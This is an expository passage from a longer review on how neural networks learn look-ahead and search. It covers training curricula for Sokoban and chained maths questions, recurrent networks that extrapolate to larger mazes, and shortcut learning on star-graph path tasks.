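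If the system solves a puzzle with a steady probability $p$, the average settles near $p$ and the expected payoff is about $p(1-p)$. This is highest for puzzles it solves half the time, and zero for puzzles it always or never solves.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 225 levels that the four modern solvers had failed to solve within ten minutes. They generated 10,000 easier versions of each level by removing boxes and targets. The table shows how many of the 225 levels the system solved as they added each component.

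| System | Levels solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Easier versions chosen at random | 30 | 13% |
| Plus a bonus for exploring unfamiliar positions | 52 | 23% |
| Plus a graph network in place of a convolutional one | 72 | 32% |
| Plus the bandit | 115 | 51% |
| Plus joint training on all 225 levels and their easier versions | 146 | 65% |
| Plus 3,137 other levels | 179 | 80% |

The bandit accounts for 43 of the 149 additional levels, so the rise from 13 to 80 percent is only partly due to the choice of training puzzles. Even without the graph network, the bandit nearly doubled the number of solved levels, from 52 to 103. In the last row, practising on the extra levels helped the system solve 33 more of the hard ones, even though the extra levels had different layouts and came without solutions.

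In a separate run on XSokoban_29, Feng and colleagues recorded which puzzles the bandit chose. It first chose all box counts equally often, soon shifted towards puzzles with few boxes, and later chose those with fourteen or fifteen more often. It never stopped choosing the puzzles with few boxes, which may also have reduced the forgetting that the team had seen in 2020.

The hard levels were in the training pool, so these counts of solved puzzles show that the system eventually found solutions but don't measure how well it would do on hard levels it had never practised. The system again ran 1,600 tree-search simulations before each push, so the network may have improved only at guiding that search.

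### Scrambling backward from the goal

Another way to get easier puzzles is to start at the goal and work backward. Feng and colleagues tested other solvers this way, using a level that their own system had solved in 210 steps. One of these solvers, Sokolution, needed less than 20 seconds for positions up to about 110 steps from the goal, 22 minutes at 140 steps, and more than 12 hours at 160. Distance from the goal therefore gives a fine scale of difficulty, at least for positions along a single solution.

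The method is particularly simple for sliding tiles. Takano used scrambles of 80 moves to train the 15-puzzle network, which had to predict the last move after every step of the scramble. A single scramble therefore provides examples from one move to 80 moves away from the goal. (The true distances are usually shorter, because random moves often lead back towards the goal, though Takano excluded moves that immediately undid the previous one.)

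All the distances appear from the start, so this isn't strictly a curriculum. It is closer to the balanced graphs of Saparov and colleagues. For puzzles whose longest solution is unknown, Takano suggests gradually lengthening the scrambles until the network can no longer predict the last move better than chance, which would be a true easy-to-hard schedule.

Random moves can teach a network to solve puzzles efficiently because a particular short route is more likely to occur by chance than a particular long one. Suppose each position allows three moves. A given two-move route from the goal then has a probability of 1/9, while a given four-move route has a probability of 1/81. If both lead to the same position, the short route will appear in training nine times as often. The network therefore learns to predict the last move of the short route, and undoing that move is the first step of the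 shorter solution.

The most likely last move isn't always the best one to undo, because many long routes can together be more probable than a short one. Takano's program therefore multiplies the network's predicted probabilities along each candidate solution and keeps the sequences with the highest products.

DeepCubeA, the earlier system, learned to estimate the distance to the goal and used that estimate in a search similar to A*. It trained on 10 billion examples, a hundred times as many as Takano used. At its widest setting, Takano's program expanded an average of 2.54 million positions per puzzle, compared with 3.28 million for DeepCubeA. Both found a shortest solution to every test puzzle. A conventional solver that used 8.51 gigabytes of memory expanded only about 32,000 positions per puzzle.

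These results measure solved puzzles, solution length and search effort, but not whether the network itself looks ahead. The wider settings again combine the network with a search algorithm that its designer supplied.

Backward scrambling avoids sparse reward because each example comes with its answer, so the network can start learning before it can solve a puzzle. But it requires a known goal and moves that can be undone, which rules out Sokoban unless a level generator pulls boxes away from their targets.

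### Longer and longer chains

Language-model researchers can make harder problems by joining easy ones. *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) used school mathematics questions and inserted the answer to each into the next. In one example, a babysitter earns 10 dollars, and the wallet in the second question costs ten times that amount. The answer to the second question is that the buyer is 5 dollars short, so the letter in the third question has five pages. The model could write out its reasoning, but training scored only the last answer.

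Researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a small language model, on single questions for 200 updates, then on chains of two questions for another 200, and so on up to chains of five. They trained other copies of the model with the same amount of computation but without this schedule. The table gives each copy's accuracy on new chains.

| Training | 1 question | 2 questions | 3 questions | 4 questions | 5 questions |
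|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single questions only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| One to five in order | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

The curriculum nearly tripled accuracy on chains of five, though the result was still below 10 percent. It also helped slightly on chains longer than any in training. On chains of six, for example, accuracy rose from zero to 3.5 percent.

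Surprisingly, training on the mixed set left the model worse than before on every chain of two or more questions. A lack of reward can't explain this, because the model could already solve most single questions and a third of the two-question chains. Mixed difficulty worked for Ran-Milo et al. and Huang et al., and one possible cause of the failure here is an unstable training run. The comparison with training only on chains of five is therefore better evidence for the curriculum than the comparison with the mixture.

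Motwani and colleagues also offer a theory of why the order matters. If mistakes on separate questions were independent, a model that answers 82.8 percent of single questions should solve 68.5 percent of two-question chains. The real figure was 35.1 percent. They conclude that longer chains need additional skills, such as keeping track of earlier results. In their model, the probability of getting step $j$ right after a correct start is $q_j = p\,\sigma_j$, where $p$ is the reliability on a single question and $\sigma_j$ is the reliability of the skills needed at that depth. The chance of getting a chain of $h$ steps right is

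$$s_h = \prod_{j=1}^{h} q_j$$

When the reward depends only on the final answer, the signal-to-noise ratio of a training update is proportional to $N s_h$, where $N$ is the number of attempts in the batch. Like $p^H$, $s_h$ shrinks exponentially as chains get longer, so the batch size needed for a useful update grows exponentially.

A curriculum first makes the early steps reliable. For a model to complete a twenty-step chain half the time, each step needs a failure rate of about 3.4 percent. Once the first nineteen steps reach this level, the model completes all of them in about 52 percent of attempts. If it still gets the last step right only half the time, about 26 percent of attempts earn the reward, which gives it plenty of successes to learn from. As a step approaches the 3.4 percent target, failures become rare and the model needs more attempts to learn from them, but the required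 batch size grows only in proportion to the length of the chain.

A dense reward, given for every correct step, leads to the same growth rate. The model gets useful feedback on the first steps immediately, but it rarely reaches the later steps until it can do the first ones reliably, so it learns them in order without a set schedule. In the theory, a curriculum with outcome-only training can therefore match dense reward without anyone checking the intermediate steps.

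The theory makes the strong assumptions that every step starts with a moderate chance of success, that each depth has its own weights, and that the model retains its earlier skills. Motwani and colleagues think it will probably retain them because short chains form part of longer ones. Feng's Sokoban network did forget, although its two-box levels weren't stages of the sixteen-box solution in the same way. Because the chains have only one way forward, the theory explains how a model could learn to carry out a long calculation but not how it would learn to compare plans. In the experiment, the model wrote out its steps and was scored on whether its final answers were correct.

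*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) reports a simpler comparison on a task from its library of puzzle generators. The researchers trained two copies of the same small Qwen model to spell words backward. One copy started with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever its performance exceeded 70 percent over 20 training steps, while the other trained on all lengths from the start. The first copy learned faster and reached higher accuracy, even on the longest words. This is useful evidence about the effect of training order because both copies trained on the same task. But reversing a word requires no choice between alternatives, and the researchers measured reward and accuracy, so the result has little direct bearing on look-ahead.

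### When easy problems get in the way

In the chained questions, the easy problems are parts of the hard ones. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) studied separate mathematics problems, where a model may learn nothing from an easy problem that it needs for a hard one. They collected 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times each. They then trained some copies of the model on only these problems, and others on these plus problems that the original model solved about 30 percent of the time.

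At first, the copy also trained on easy problems improved faster on the hard ones, but it then levelled off and the copy trained only on hard problems overtook it. The table shows the final scores on the hard training problems and on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition not used in training. The hints, explained below, are the researchers' own remedy.

| Training set | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, best of sixteen | AIME 2025, one attempt |
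|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| Hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |
| Hard, with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| Hard, with hints, and about 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% |

The first row helps explain how training on hard problems alone could work at all. The untrained model solved a few of these problems when the researchers tested it again, despite the 128 earlier failures, so training occasionally had a success to reinforce.

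Qu and colleagues attribute the plateau to ray interference, in which training keeps improving the model on problems that already earn reward, and this hinders progress on the others. The model learns from its own attempts, so the problems it can sometimes solve dominate the updates. If it solves a problem with probability $p$, the variance of its reward is $p(1-p)$, the same quantity that the Sokoban bandit tracks. This is 0.21 for a problem it solves 30 percent of the time, but about 0.001 for one it solves once in a thousand attempts. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so the large updates from easy problems can push it away from the rare approaches that would solve a hard one.

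To see this effect more clearly, they trained the model on just one easy and one hard problem. They tried two easy problems of similar difficulty, one closely related to the hard problem and one unrelated. With the unrelated problem, the model learned the hard one much more slowly than with no easy problem. The paper is inconsistent about the related problem. According to the main text, it slightly sped up learning, but according to a figure caption, the hard problem took many more steps to learn than when trained alone. In either case, the effect of an easy problem depended on how closely it was related to the hard one, not just on how easy it was.

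On AIME, however, the copies trained with easy problems did better than the copy trained only on hard ones, probably because AIME problems are closer in difficulty to the easy set. So the easy problems held back progress on the hardest training problems but improved the model's results elsewhere.

Three differences could reconcile this result with the success of the chained questions. Motwani's curriculum introduced one length at a time, whereas Qu and colleagues trained on easy and hard problems together. Their set also had a wide gap between problems the model solved 30 percent of the time and problems it almost never solved, and the relay effect breaks down when there is such a gap. Finally, their easy problems were not steps towards the hard ones. The two-problem experiment supports this last explanation but can't rule out the others.

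Qu and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles working backward from the goal. They give the model the opening part of a human-written solution as a hint and reward it for finishing correctly, which is like starting a puzzle several moves closer to the end. Half of the hard training problems come with the hint and half without. With this method, the model made good progress on the hard problems even when training also included about 1,000 easy ones (see table).

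The benefit carried over to problems without hints, apparently because the model often goes back over earlier steps as it reasons. When told not to repeat or revisit anything in the hint, the model did better on problems with hints and worse on those without. All of these results measure correct answers, and the model again wrote out its reasoning.

### Evolving Sokoban levels

In Sokoban, a program can create the missing intermediate levels by making small changes to existing ones. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. Their agents trained on nine-by-nine levels and earned reward only for finishing, with more reward for fewer steps. The researchers then tested the agents on twenty hand-designed levels not used in training.

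Agents trained on random levels solved none of the test levels. Most random levels are impossible, because a single unreachable box or target makes a level unsolvable. Replaying the most useful random levels raised the average success rate to 36 percent. ACCEL, a method that also edits useful levels and keeps the promising new versions, reached 51 percent. One of its edits adds or removes a box and a target together, so difficulty can increase in small steps.

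These methods judge how useful a level is by estimating regret, the difference between the best possible return on the level and the agent's current return. The best possible return is usually unknown, so one estimate, MaxMC, instead uses the highest return the agent has ever had on the level. Another, Maximised Negative Advantage, is based on attempts that went worse than the agent's own value estimates suggested they could have.

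Whether editing levels helped depended on the estimate used. Replaying random levels gave a success rate of 36 percent with either estimate. Adding edits raised this to 51 percent with MaxMC but lowered it to 21 percent with Maximised Negative Advantage. Gradual changes to levels are therefore not enough if the program keeps the wrong levels. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC suits Sokoban because many of the solvable random levels are already difficult.

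They also tested a method that selects random levels by $p(1-p)$, which reached only 2 percent. Feng's bandit had worked very well with nearly the same criterion, but it chose from simplified versions of real levels, some of which its tree search could solve from the start. A rule for choosing levels at the edge of an agent's ability helps little if almost no such levels are available.

The study tested agents on twenty unseen levels, and no method solved as many as four. Unlike Feng's systems, these agents had no tree search to look ahead with. Their version of the game also gives them less reason to look ahead than ordinary Sokoban does, because an agent that pushes a box into a corner can use a reset action to return the player and all the boxes to their starting positions.

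## Training on small instances and computing longer on large ones

A curriculum adds harder puzzles during training. Other experiments train a network on small puzzles, then test it on larger ones and let it compute for longer, to see whether it has learned a step that it can usefully repeat. Most of these experiments change difficulty only at test time, so they can't show whether training on harder puzzles would have produced a different procedure.

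### One block of layers, repeated

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, built networks around a block of four layers that runs again and again on its own output, with the same weights each time. Each run is an iteration. The number of iterations is fixed in training, but researchers can raise it afterwards without retraining, and they can read an answer from the network after any iteration. The team used three tasks:

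- **Prefix sums.** The input is a string of bits, and each output bit tells whether the number of ones so far is odd. For example, 1001 becomes 1110. The networks trained on 10,000 strings of 32 bits, and the main tests used 40 and 44 bits.
- **Mazes.** The network marks every square on the shortest path. It trained on 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 squares (walls count as squares) and took its test on 10,000 mazes of 13 by 13.
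- **Chess puzzles.** The network marks the square the best move starts from and the square it ends on. It trained on 600,000 puzzles with a difficulty rating below 1,385, and the tests used harder ones.

An answer counted as correct only if every bit or square was right. With ten iterations, the repeating network solved 31 percent of the 40-bit strings, while a feedforward network with as many layers solved 25 percent. With extra iterations, repeating networks solved more than 90 percent. Feedforward networks with up to 528 layers solved at most 53 percent, so extra depth alone doesn't explain the gain. Maze networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes, and over 70 percent with five more iterations. Chess gains were modest, and the team warned that a puzzle's rating may be a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

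When the team also trained both kinds of network directly on the longer strings and larger mazes, the difference almost disappeared. Both solved over 99 percent of new strings and over 97 percent of new mazes. Two networks can therefore score equally well at the size they trained on, even if only one learns something that carries over to larger puzzles.

Such a procedure need not involve search. In a prefix sum, each output bit depends only on the previous output bit and the current input bit, so there are no alternatives to try. The network's intermediate answers settled in order from the first bit to the last, as one would expect from a running tally.

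### Why extra iterations can ruin an answer

In one of the 2021 maze examples, the network found the correct path, kept it for two iterations and then flipped a few squares. Schwarzschild and colleagues worked around such errors by taking the answer from the iteration in which the network was most confident. Bansal, Emam and colleagues called the problem overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) and tried to address two likely causes.

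One is that the network received the maze only at the start. Small errors in its internal state can build up until the state no longer contains an accurate copy of the maze. The other is that training scored the answer after a fixed number of iterations. A network can then learn behaviour that works at the fifth iteration and does damage at the fiftieth, and nothing in training teaches it to leave a finished answer alone. (The gain from thinking steps in Sokoban also shrank when the agent had more than sixteen.)

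Bansal and colleagues' first remedy, which they called recall, feeds the puzzle back in at every iteration. If $\phi_t$ is the internal state after iteration $t$, $x$ is the puzzle and $r$ is the repeated block, then

$$\phi_t = r(\phi_{t-1}, x)$$

The second remedy is progressive training. The network first runs for a random number of iterations that don't count towards training. It then continues from the resulting state for another random number of iterations and is trained on the answer it reaches. With a maximum of 30 iterations, for example, it might run for 12 and then be trained on its answer after 7 more. Because the starting state keeps changing, the network has to learn a step that improves a partial solution at any stage.

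After training on 32-bit strings, networks with both remedies solved over 97 percent of 512-bit strings in about 200 iterations. Networks with recall alone reached the same accuracy but took about twice as many iterations. The older design solved none. After training only on 9-by-9 mazes, networks with recall alone solved 83 percent of 59-by-59 mazes, and those with both remedies solved 97 percent. They also solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201 by 201, and 20 of the 26 failures had just one wrong pixel.

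The team's interventions are better evidence than these scores that the network learned a general procedure. They erased the internal state of a network that had already solved a maze, and it solved the maze again. When they replaced the state with one from a different maze, the network returned to the solution for its input maze. When they moved the goal two steps closer, it corrected the path within a few iterations. The network was evidently still using the input maze to find the path, whatever state it started from.

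*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) retested the released maze network on 32 mazes of each size. The network's answers to all the 9-by-9 mazes were correct from iteration 25 to iteration 120, so it no longer lost finished answers at that size. On average, a square's answer last changed after 6.2 iterations in these mazes and after 19.7 in 33-by-33 mazes. The larger mazes have about 13 times as many squares but needed only about three times as many iterations, which suggests that the network works on many squares at once.

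A simple condition guarantees that an answer will survive further iterations. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, add up how far the internal state $z$ will still move after iteration $t$:

$$R_t = \sum_{u \ge t} \|z_{u+1} - z_u\|$$

If $R_t$ is smaller than the distance the state can move without changing the answer, the answer is final, though it can still be wrong. Suppose the next iteration moves the state by 0.1 and each later one moves it half as far as the one before. The remaining movement is 0.2, so if the state can move 0.3 without changing the answer, the answer won't change.

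A network's answer can stay correct even if its internal state never converges. Bansal and colleagues had described their networks as converging to a fixed point. But when Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues ran the maze network for more than 3,000 iterations in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024), its state usually ended up alternating between two points. Its solutions were no less correct when this happened.

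### Filling dead ends

The rule of blocking off dead ends is enough to solve the mazes in these experiments. In every round, it fills each open square that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal. In the maze below, `S` is the start, `G` is the goal, and dots and digits are open squares. Each digit gives the round in which the rule fills that square.

```
#########
#S..#...#
###.#.#.#
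#56...#G#
#4#####4#
#321#123#
#########
```

In round 1, the rule fills the tips of the two dead-end passages. The squares behind them then become dead ends and are filled in turn, and this continues until round 6. The 13 squares that remain are the path from start to goal. Whether a square is filled depends only on its immediate neighbours.

The rule does compute something about the future. In the row that begins with 5 and 6, the player reaches a fork after three squares. The goal is eight moves away to the right, and the left passage ends after six. The look-ahead depth at the fork is 6 by the formula used for graphs, and the rule needs exactly six rounds to close off the left passage. Under the definitions used here, this is arguably look-ahead, carried out for every passage at once, but it isn't search because the rule never compares routes.

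Opening the wall square in the middle of the top row creates a loop. The shortest route now runs straight along the top and takes 8 moves instead of 12. The rule still fills the ten numbered squares, but it also keeps the five squares of the old detour, however many rounds it runs, because every square on the loop has at least two open neighbours.

### Larger mazes and different mazes

The training mazes and larger test mazes of Bansal and colleagues all had no loops and a starting point with exactly one open neighbour. Knutson and colleagues changed each property separately and retested the trained network.

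With 3,000 iterations, the first network solved all the test mazes up to 99 by 99. But when the start could have several open neighbours, its accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 percent. The accuracy of a second network with a different design fell to 94 percent. Loops lowered accuracy more, and running the first network beyond 30 iterations didn't help.

When the network failed on mazes with loops, its answers kept the loop, as dead-end filling does, which suggested that it had learned that method. Knutson and colleagues compared its output with that of dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes with various sizes and numbers of loops. The two agreed on 98.8 percent, including mazes where both were wrong. Shared errors are much stronger evidence than shared successes, since any correct method gives the right path. The match isn't complete, though, because the two differ when the start can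 be anywhere. If the start in the diagram moves to the fork, dead-end filling fills the old starting passage from its tip and still finds the path, but the network failed on over a quarter of small mazes with unrestricted starts.

Knutson and colleagues suggest that this may be goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. The comparison with Hubinger's red doors partly fits, because "the shortest path" and "whatever remains after filling dead ends" were the same squares in every training maze. But the network may have no internal objective and could just be carrying out a rule that stops being correct when there are loops.

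Success on larger mazes rules out memorized answers but doesn't show which procedure the network uses, and even success on mazes with loops wouldn't prove that it compares plans. The network could spread outward from the goal by one square per iteration, record each square's distance, and then move from the start to squares with smaller and smaller distances. A neural cellular automaton, which updates each square of a grid from nearby squares, can also solve mazes. One trained on 30-by-30 mazes in *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) found a valid path in all 1,000 mazes from a different generator and a shortest path in 99.4 percent.

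A larger puzzle doesn't always need a deeper solution. Viakhirev and colleagues tested size and depth separately on graph problems in which the network works out which points can be reached from a starting point. When every graph had 16 points, their main network trained on short routes and then solved 92 percent of problems at the first distance beyond those in training. But networks that did well on small graphs did not transfer at all to larger ones. In Sudoku, where the grid size is fixed, extra iterations raised accuracy from 19 to 34 percent on puzzles with more blanks than those in training. That gain depended on a training penalty that encouraged the network's internal state to settle. Without it, accuracy never rose above about 3 percent.

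In their most useful experiment on how training affects learned procedures, Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9 by 9 mazes with different numbers of loops. Opening each wall with a probability of 1 percent greatly improved accuracy across the whole range of tests. But as the number of loops in training increased, the networks generalised less well to larger mazes, and the researchers couldn't match their behaviour to any known algorithm. With more varied training, the networks thus learned something broader, but it didn't work at every size as the narrow rule had. A better procedure for mazes with loops exists, but these networks apparently didn't learn it cleanly.

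### Training against a critic

*DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) kept the small training mazes but changed how training scores an answer. Normally, a square's target is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the other. DART adds a little random noise to these targets without changing which label is correct. A second network, the critic, is given the puzzle and learns to distinguish these noisy correct solutions from the first network's answers. The first network is trained both to match the correct solution and to score well with the critic. The idea is that larger mazes have more possible wrong paths, so a network needs guidance that keeps its intermediate answers close to plausible ones.

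All the networks in the table had recall. The maze networks trained on 9-by-9 mazes, and the chess networks on the 500,000 easiest puzzles. The maze columns and the first chess column give accuracy at the best iteration.

| Training | 13×13 mazes | 31×31 mazes | Harder chess puzzles | Chess after 50 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 73.9% | 80.8% | 0.9% |
| Progressive | 99.2% | 75.0% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
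| DART | 100% | 99.9% | 84.8% | 11.1% |
| DART and progressive | 100% | 98.8% | 83.6% | 83.5% |

DART solved the problem with the larger mazes but not the overthinking in chess, which still required progressive training. The averages for standard training combine very different runs. In one, the network solved nearly every 31-by-31 maze, and in another only about 48 percent. Progressive training did much worse here than in 2022, when Bansal and colleagues reported 97 percent on 59-by-59 mazes. Extrapolation of this kind seems to depend a good deal on luck or details of the set-up, so a single successful network is weak evidence about a training method.

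Label smoothing, a simpler change that makes every target slightly less certain, accounts for much of DART's success on mazes. It reached 98.2 percent on the 31-by-31 mazes without a critic, but in chess its accuracy fell to 0.1 percent after 50 iterations. On Sudoku, networks trained with 20 percent of the squares blank solved 38.0 percent of puzzles with half the squares blank, compared with 32.4 percent under standard training. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that DART mainly makes the computation more stable and doesn't solve the underlying search problem. Their networks have no explicit way to verify a candidate, explore alternatives or go back.

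### Training on long mazes from the start

Networks can also learn to solve long mazes by training on them directly. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, trained a Tiny Recursive Model on 1,000 mazes of 30 by 30 squares, each with a shortest-path length above 110. The network has only two layers and 7 million weights. It keeps a draft answer and a second internal state for intermediate results. It updates the second state several times, revises the draft, and repeats the process. On 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, it found the correct path in 85.3 percent. A network with 27 million weights that predicted the path without this repetition solved none.

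The model's real ability is probably higher. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found a fault in the training data. The original code flips and rotates each maze and its solution to create extra examples. Many of these mazes have several shortest paths, but the test accepts only the one that a tie-breaking rule selects, and a flipped path can break that rule. With corrected paths, the same model reached 94.5 percent at its best point in training. In their runs, it got 11.7 percent with the faulty paths and 84.6 percent without any flips or rotations. The published 85.3 percent is therefore hard to explain if that run used the faulty paths.

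According to *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), a maze in this collection can have between ten thousand and ten billion equally short paths, so part of the task is guessing which one is marked correct. On mazes of similar length with a single shortest path, that study's networks with as few as 9,000 weights solved about 99 percent. The study's recipe describes these as "perfect mazes", a term that usually means mazes without loops, which dead-end filling would solve.

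These networks learned from long puzzles without any short ones, while Xu and colleagues' networks, trained on star graphs of a single depth, failed at six steps. The most important difference may be the supervision. Xu and colleagues scored only the first point their networks named, while Jolicoeur-Martineau scored every square of the maze on up to 16 successive drafts.

Scoring the whole path could help a network learn from long mazes, because it rewards each easy step towards the solution. In the small maze above, a network that has learned one round of dead-end filling removes two of the ten wrong squares. A second round removes two more, so each small improvement raises the score. If training scored only the choice at the fork, the first five rounds would not raise the score, because the left passage stays open until the sixth.

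Full supervision can't be the whole explanation, since the network without repetition also trained on complete paths and scored zero. Bachmann and Nagarajan's transformers also trained on whole paths and failed, but they learned to predict each point given the correct earlier points, so most of the path required no look-ahead. The maze and star-graph experiments also differ in architecture and input. A clean test would train two copies of the same recursive network on the same long mazes, one with every square as a target and the other with only the correct turn at the first fork.

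## Shortcuts that survive harder training

The transformers in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* were trained on complete paths, but they did no better than guessing at the only fork. They had learned a shortcut, which persisted when Bachmann and Nagarajan made the paths nearly five times as long. In this and several later experiments, networks still relied on a shortcut when the puzzles were longer or deeper, but removing the cue it depended on changed what they learned.

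### Copying the rest of the path

In this version of the star-graph task, the network writes out the whole path. For the small graph used earlier, the task looks like this:

```
connections:  8-5   4-7   1-9   2-8   7-1   4-2
start: 4      goal: 5      path: 4 2 8 5
```

Next-token training normally uses teacher forcing, where the network predicts each token after seeing the correct tokens before it, even if it would have written different ones. When it predicts the 8, it has already seen the 2, so it can find the connection that starts with 2 and copy the other end. It can get the 5 the same way. Only the 2 requires look-ahead, because the start connects to both 7 and 2.

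Bachmann and Nagarajan called this copying the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's involuntary signals. The cheat works on every new training graph because it uses the part of the answer revealed during training, whereas most shortcuts use something in the puzzle itself.

The experiment used a small transformer, the larger pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba (a recurrent network), each trained on 200,000 graphs of each shape. The test for copying placed a random neighbour of the start in the answer and let the network continue. On graphs with up to ten branches, the network followed that branch to its tip 96 to 100 percent of the time, whether or not the goal was there.

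Once a network can copy, only the first point still provides a training signal for look-ahead, and that signal is weak. Suppose tracing the path back takes one operation per step, and training has to pick each operation from $|C|$ candidates. A path of $l$ steps then allows $|C|^l$ combinations, and a single wrong operation makes the answer useless. With ten candidates, there are 10,000 combinations for four steps and $10^{19}$ for nineteen. Bachmann and Nagarajan note, however, that a network that already tends to repeat one operation has only ten combinations to try. The looped maze networks have that tendency built in.

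The table shows how often GPT-2 Large answered correctly after four kinds of training. "Hidden answers" means that identical blank tokens replaced the correct earlier points, so the network had nothing to copy from.

| Graph | Whole path, teacher forcing | First point only | Path in reverse | Hidden answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 branches of 4 steps | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 branches of 19 steps | 49.2% | 50.4% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
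| 5 branches of 4 steps | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 branches of 4 steps | 10.3% | 10.4% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 branches of 4 steps | 3.5% | 4.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

The network learned the reversed path easily, because every point on the way back from the goal has only one predecessor. Hiding the answers also let it learn the first point on three of the five shapes. On the other two, the task became so hard that the network couldn't fit even the training graphs.

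Training on the first point alone, as Xu and colleagues also did, was no better than teacher forcing. The network therefore wouldn't have found the solution even without the cheat. The cheat does harm by letting the network predict the rest of the path without learning to trace backwards, which those later points could have taught it.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) repeated both experiments with two million graphs and eleven runs per setting, and every run failed. When the input instead gave the start and goal before the graph and kept each branch's connections in order, every run succeeded. Frydenlund concludes that part of the difficulty comes from how the input represents the graph. But with each branch in order, the correct first point is always the same number of places before the goal within the graph, so a network could find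 it by position without looking ahead.

### Longer branches and extra forks

With two branches of $m$ steps, copying gives the right answer for every point after the first, and guessing is right half the time for the first. Average accuracy over all the points is therefore 87.5 percent for $m = 4$ and 97.4 percent for $m = 19$, although the shortcut finds the whole path only half the time in both cases. Lengthening the branches makes the puzzle deeper, but it also makes the one difficult decision a smaller part of what is scored in training.

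Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, removed the cue instead by using binary trees. These fork at every step, so the correct path so far always leaves two candidates for the next point. On two-branch star graphs, networks trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50 percent accuracy regardless of their size or the amount of data. On the trees, they began to learn, and larger networks and more data improved the results, even though a tree has more forks than a star.

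The trees also introduced decisions of several depths, since the last fork in each tree is right next to the goal, the one before it is a step further away, and so on. Mixed depths helped networks learn in the earlier graph experiments, and they may have helped here. To separate the two explanations, one could train on the same trees but score only the first fork.

Harder training instances can also make a network more likely to learn a shortcut. In the connectivity experiments described earlier, training on graphs that were too deep for the network led it to count connections instead of following them.

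### Predicting further than the next token

Huang, Zhou and colleagues also tried multi-token prediction, in which the network predicts several future tokens from the same position. The network can't copy the later tokens, because its input doesn't yet include the points that lead to them. On star graphs with two branches of four steps, predicting just one extra token raised accuracy from 50 to 100 percent with 500,000 training graphs. Multi-token prediction also did better on most of the trees, so preventing copying can't be its only benefit.

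They explain the rest with a proof about a two-layer transformer. Predicting the extra token trains the first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer then learns to find the point before it. The proof covers only two-step branches, where the answer is the goal's neighbour, but a standard eight-layer transformer showed similar attention patterns on four-step branches.

Next-latent prediction, which Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, changes the training objective in another way. A small second network receives the transformer's internal state $h_t$ and the next token $x_{t+1}$, and has to predict the transformer's next internal state:

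$$\hat h_{t+1} = p_\psi(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

The prediction can be repeated for several steps, each time starting from the previous prediction. Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{state}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

The terms measure the error in predicting the next token, the distance between predicted and actual states, and the difference between the token probabilities that those states imply. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms. After training, the transformer works without the second network.

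Copying is then not enough, because the second network can't look back at the list of connections. In the example, it gets the state at the start and the token 2, and has to predict a state from which the 8 follows. So the state at the start must already contain information about what comes after 2. The route to the goal would be enough, but in principle so would a list of every connection.

With 200,000 training graphs, Teoh and colleagues got close to 100 percent accuracy on all three graph shapes: two branches of nine steps, five branches of four, and seven branches of six. None of the other training methods they compared solved all three. They also prove that if both the token and the state predictions are perfect, each state contains everything the network needs to predict the rest of the sequence. This proof can't explain the result because it assumes perfect token prediction, which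 already includes getting the first point right.

The result is strong evidence that the training objective caused the earlier failure. It is weaker evidence about what the network learned, because the team didn't examine how the network finds the path. They also repeated the state prediction just often enough to reach the goal, which requires knowing the branch length in advance.

Results on Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, are some evidence that the benefit isn't specific to star graphs. Models that haven't planned ahead often can't reach the target with the last equation, and write a false one that ends in the right number. With the state predicted only one step ahead, 54.8 percent of final equations were valid, compared with 42.3 percent for the next best method.

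### Filling in the path from the goal

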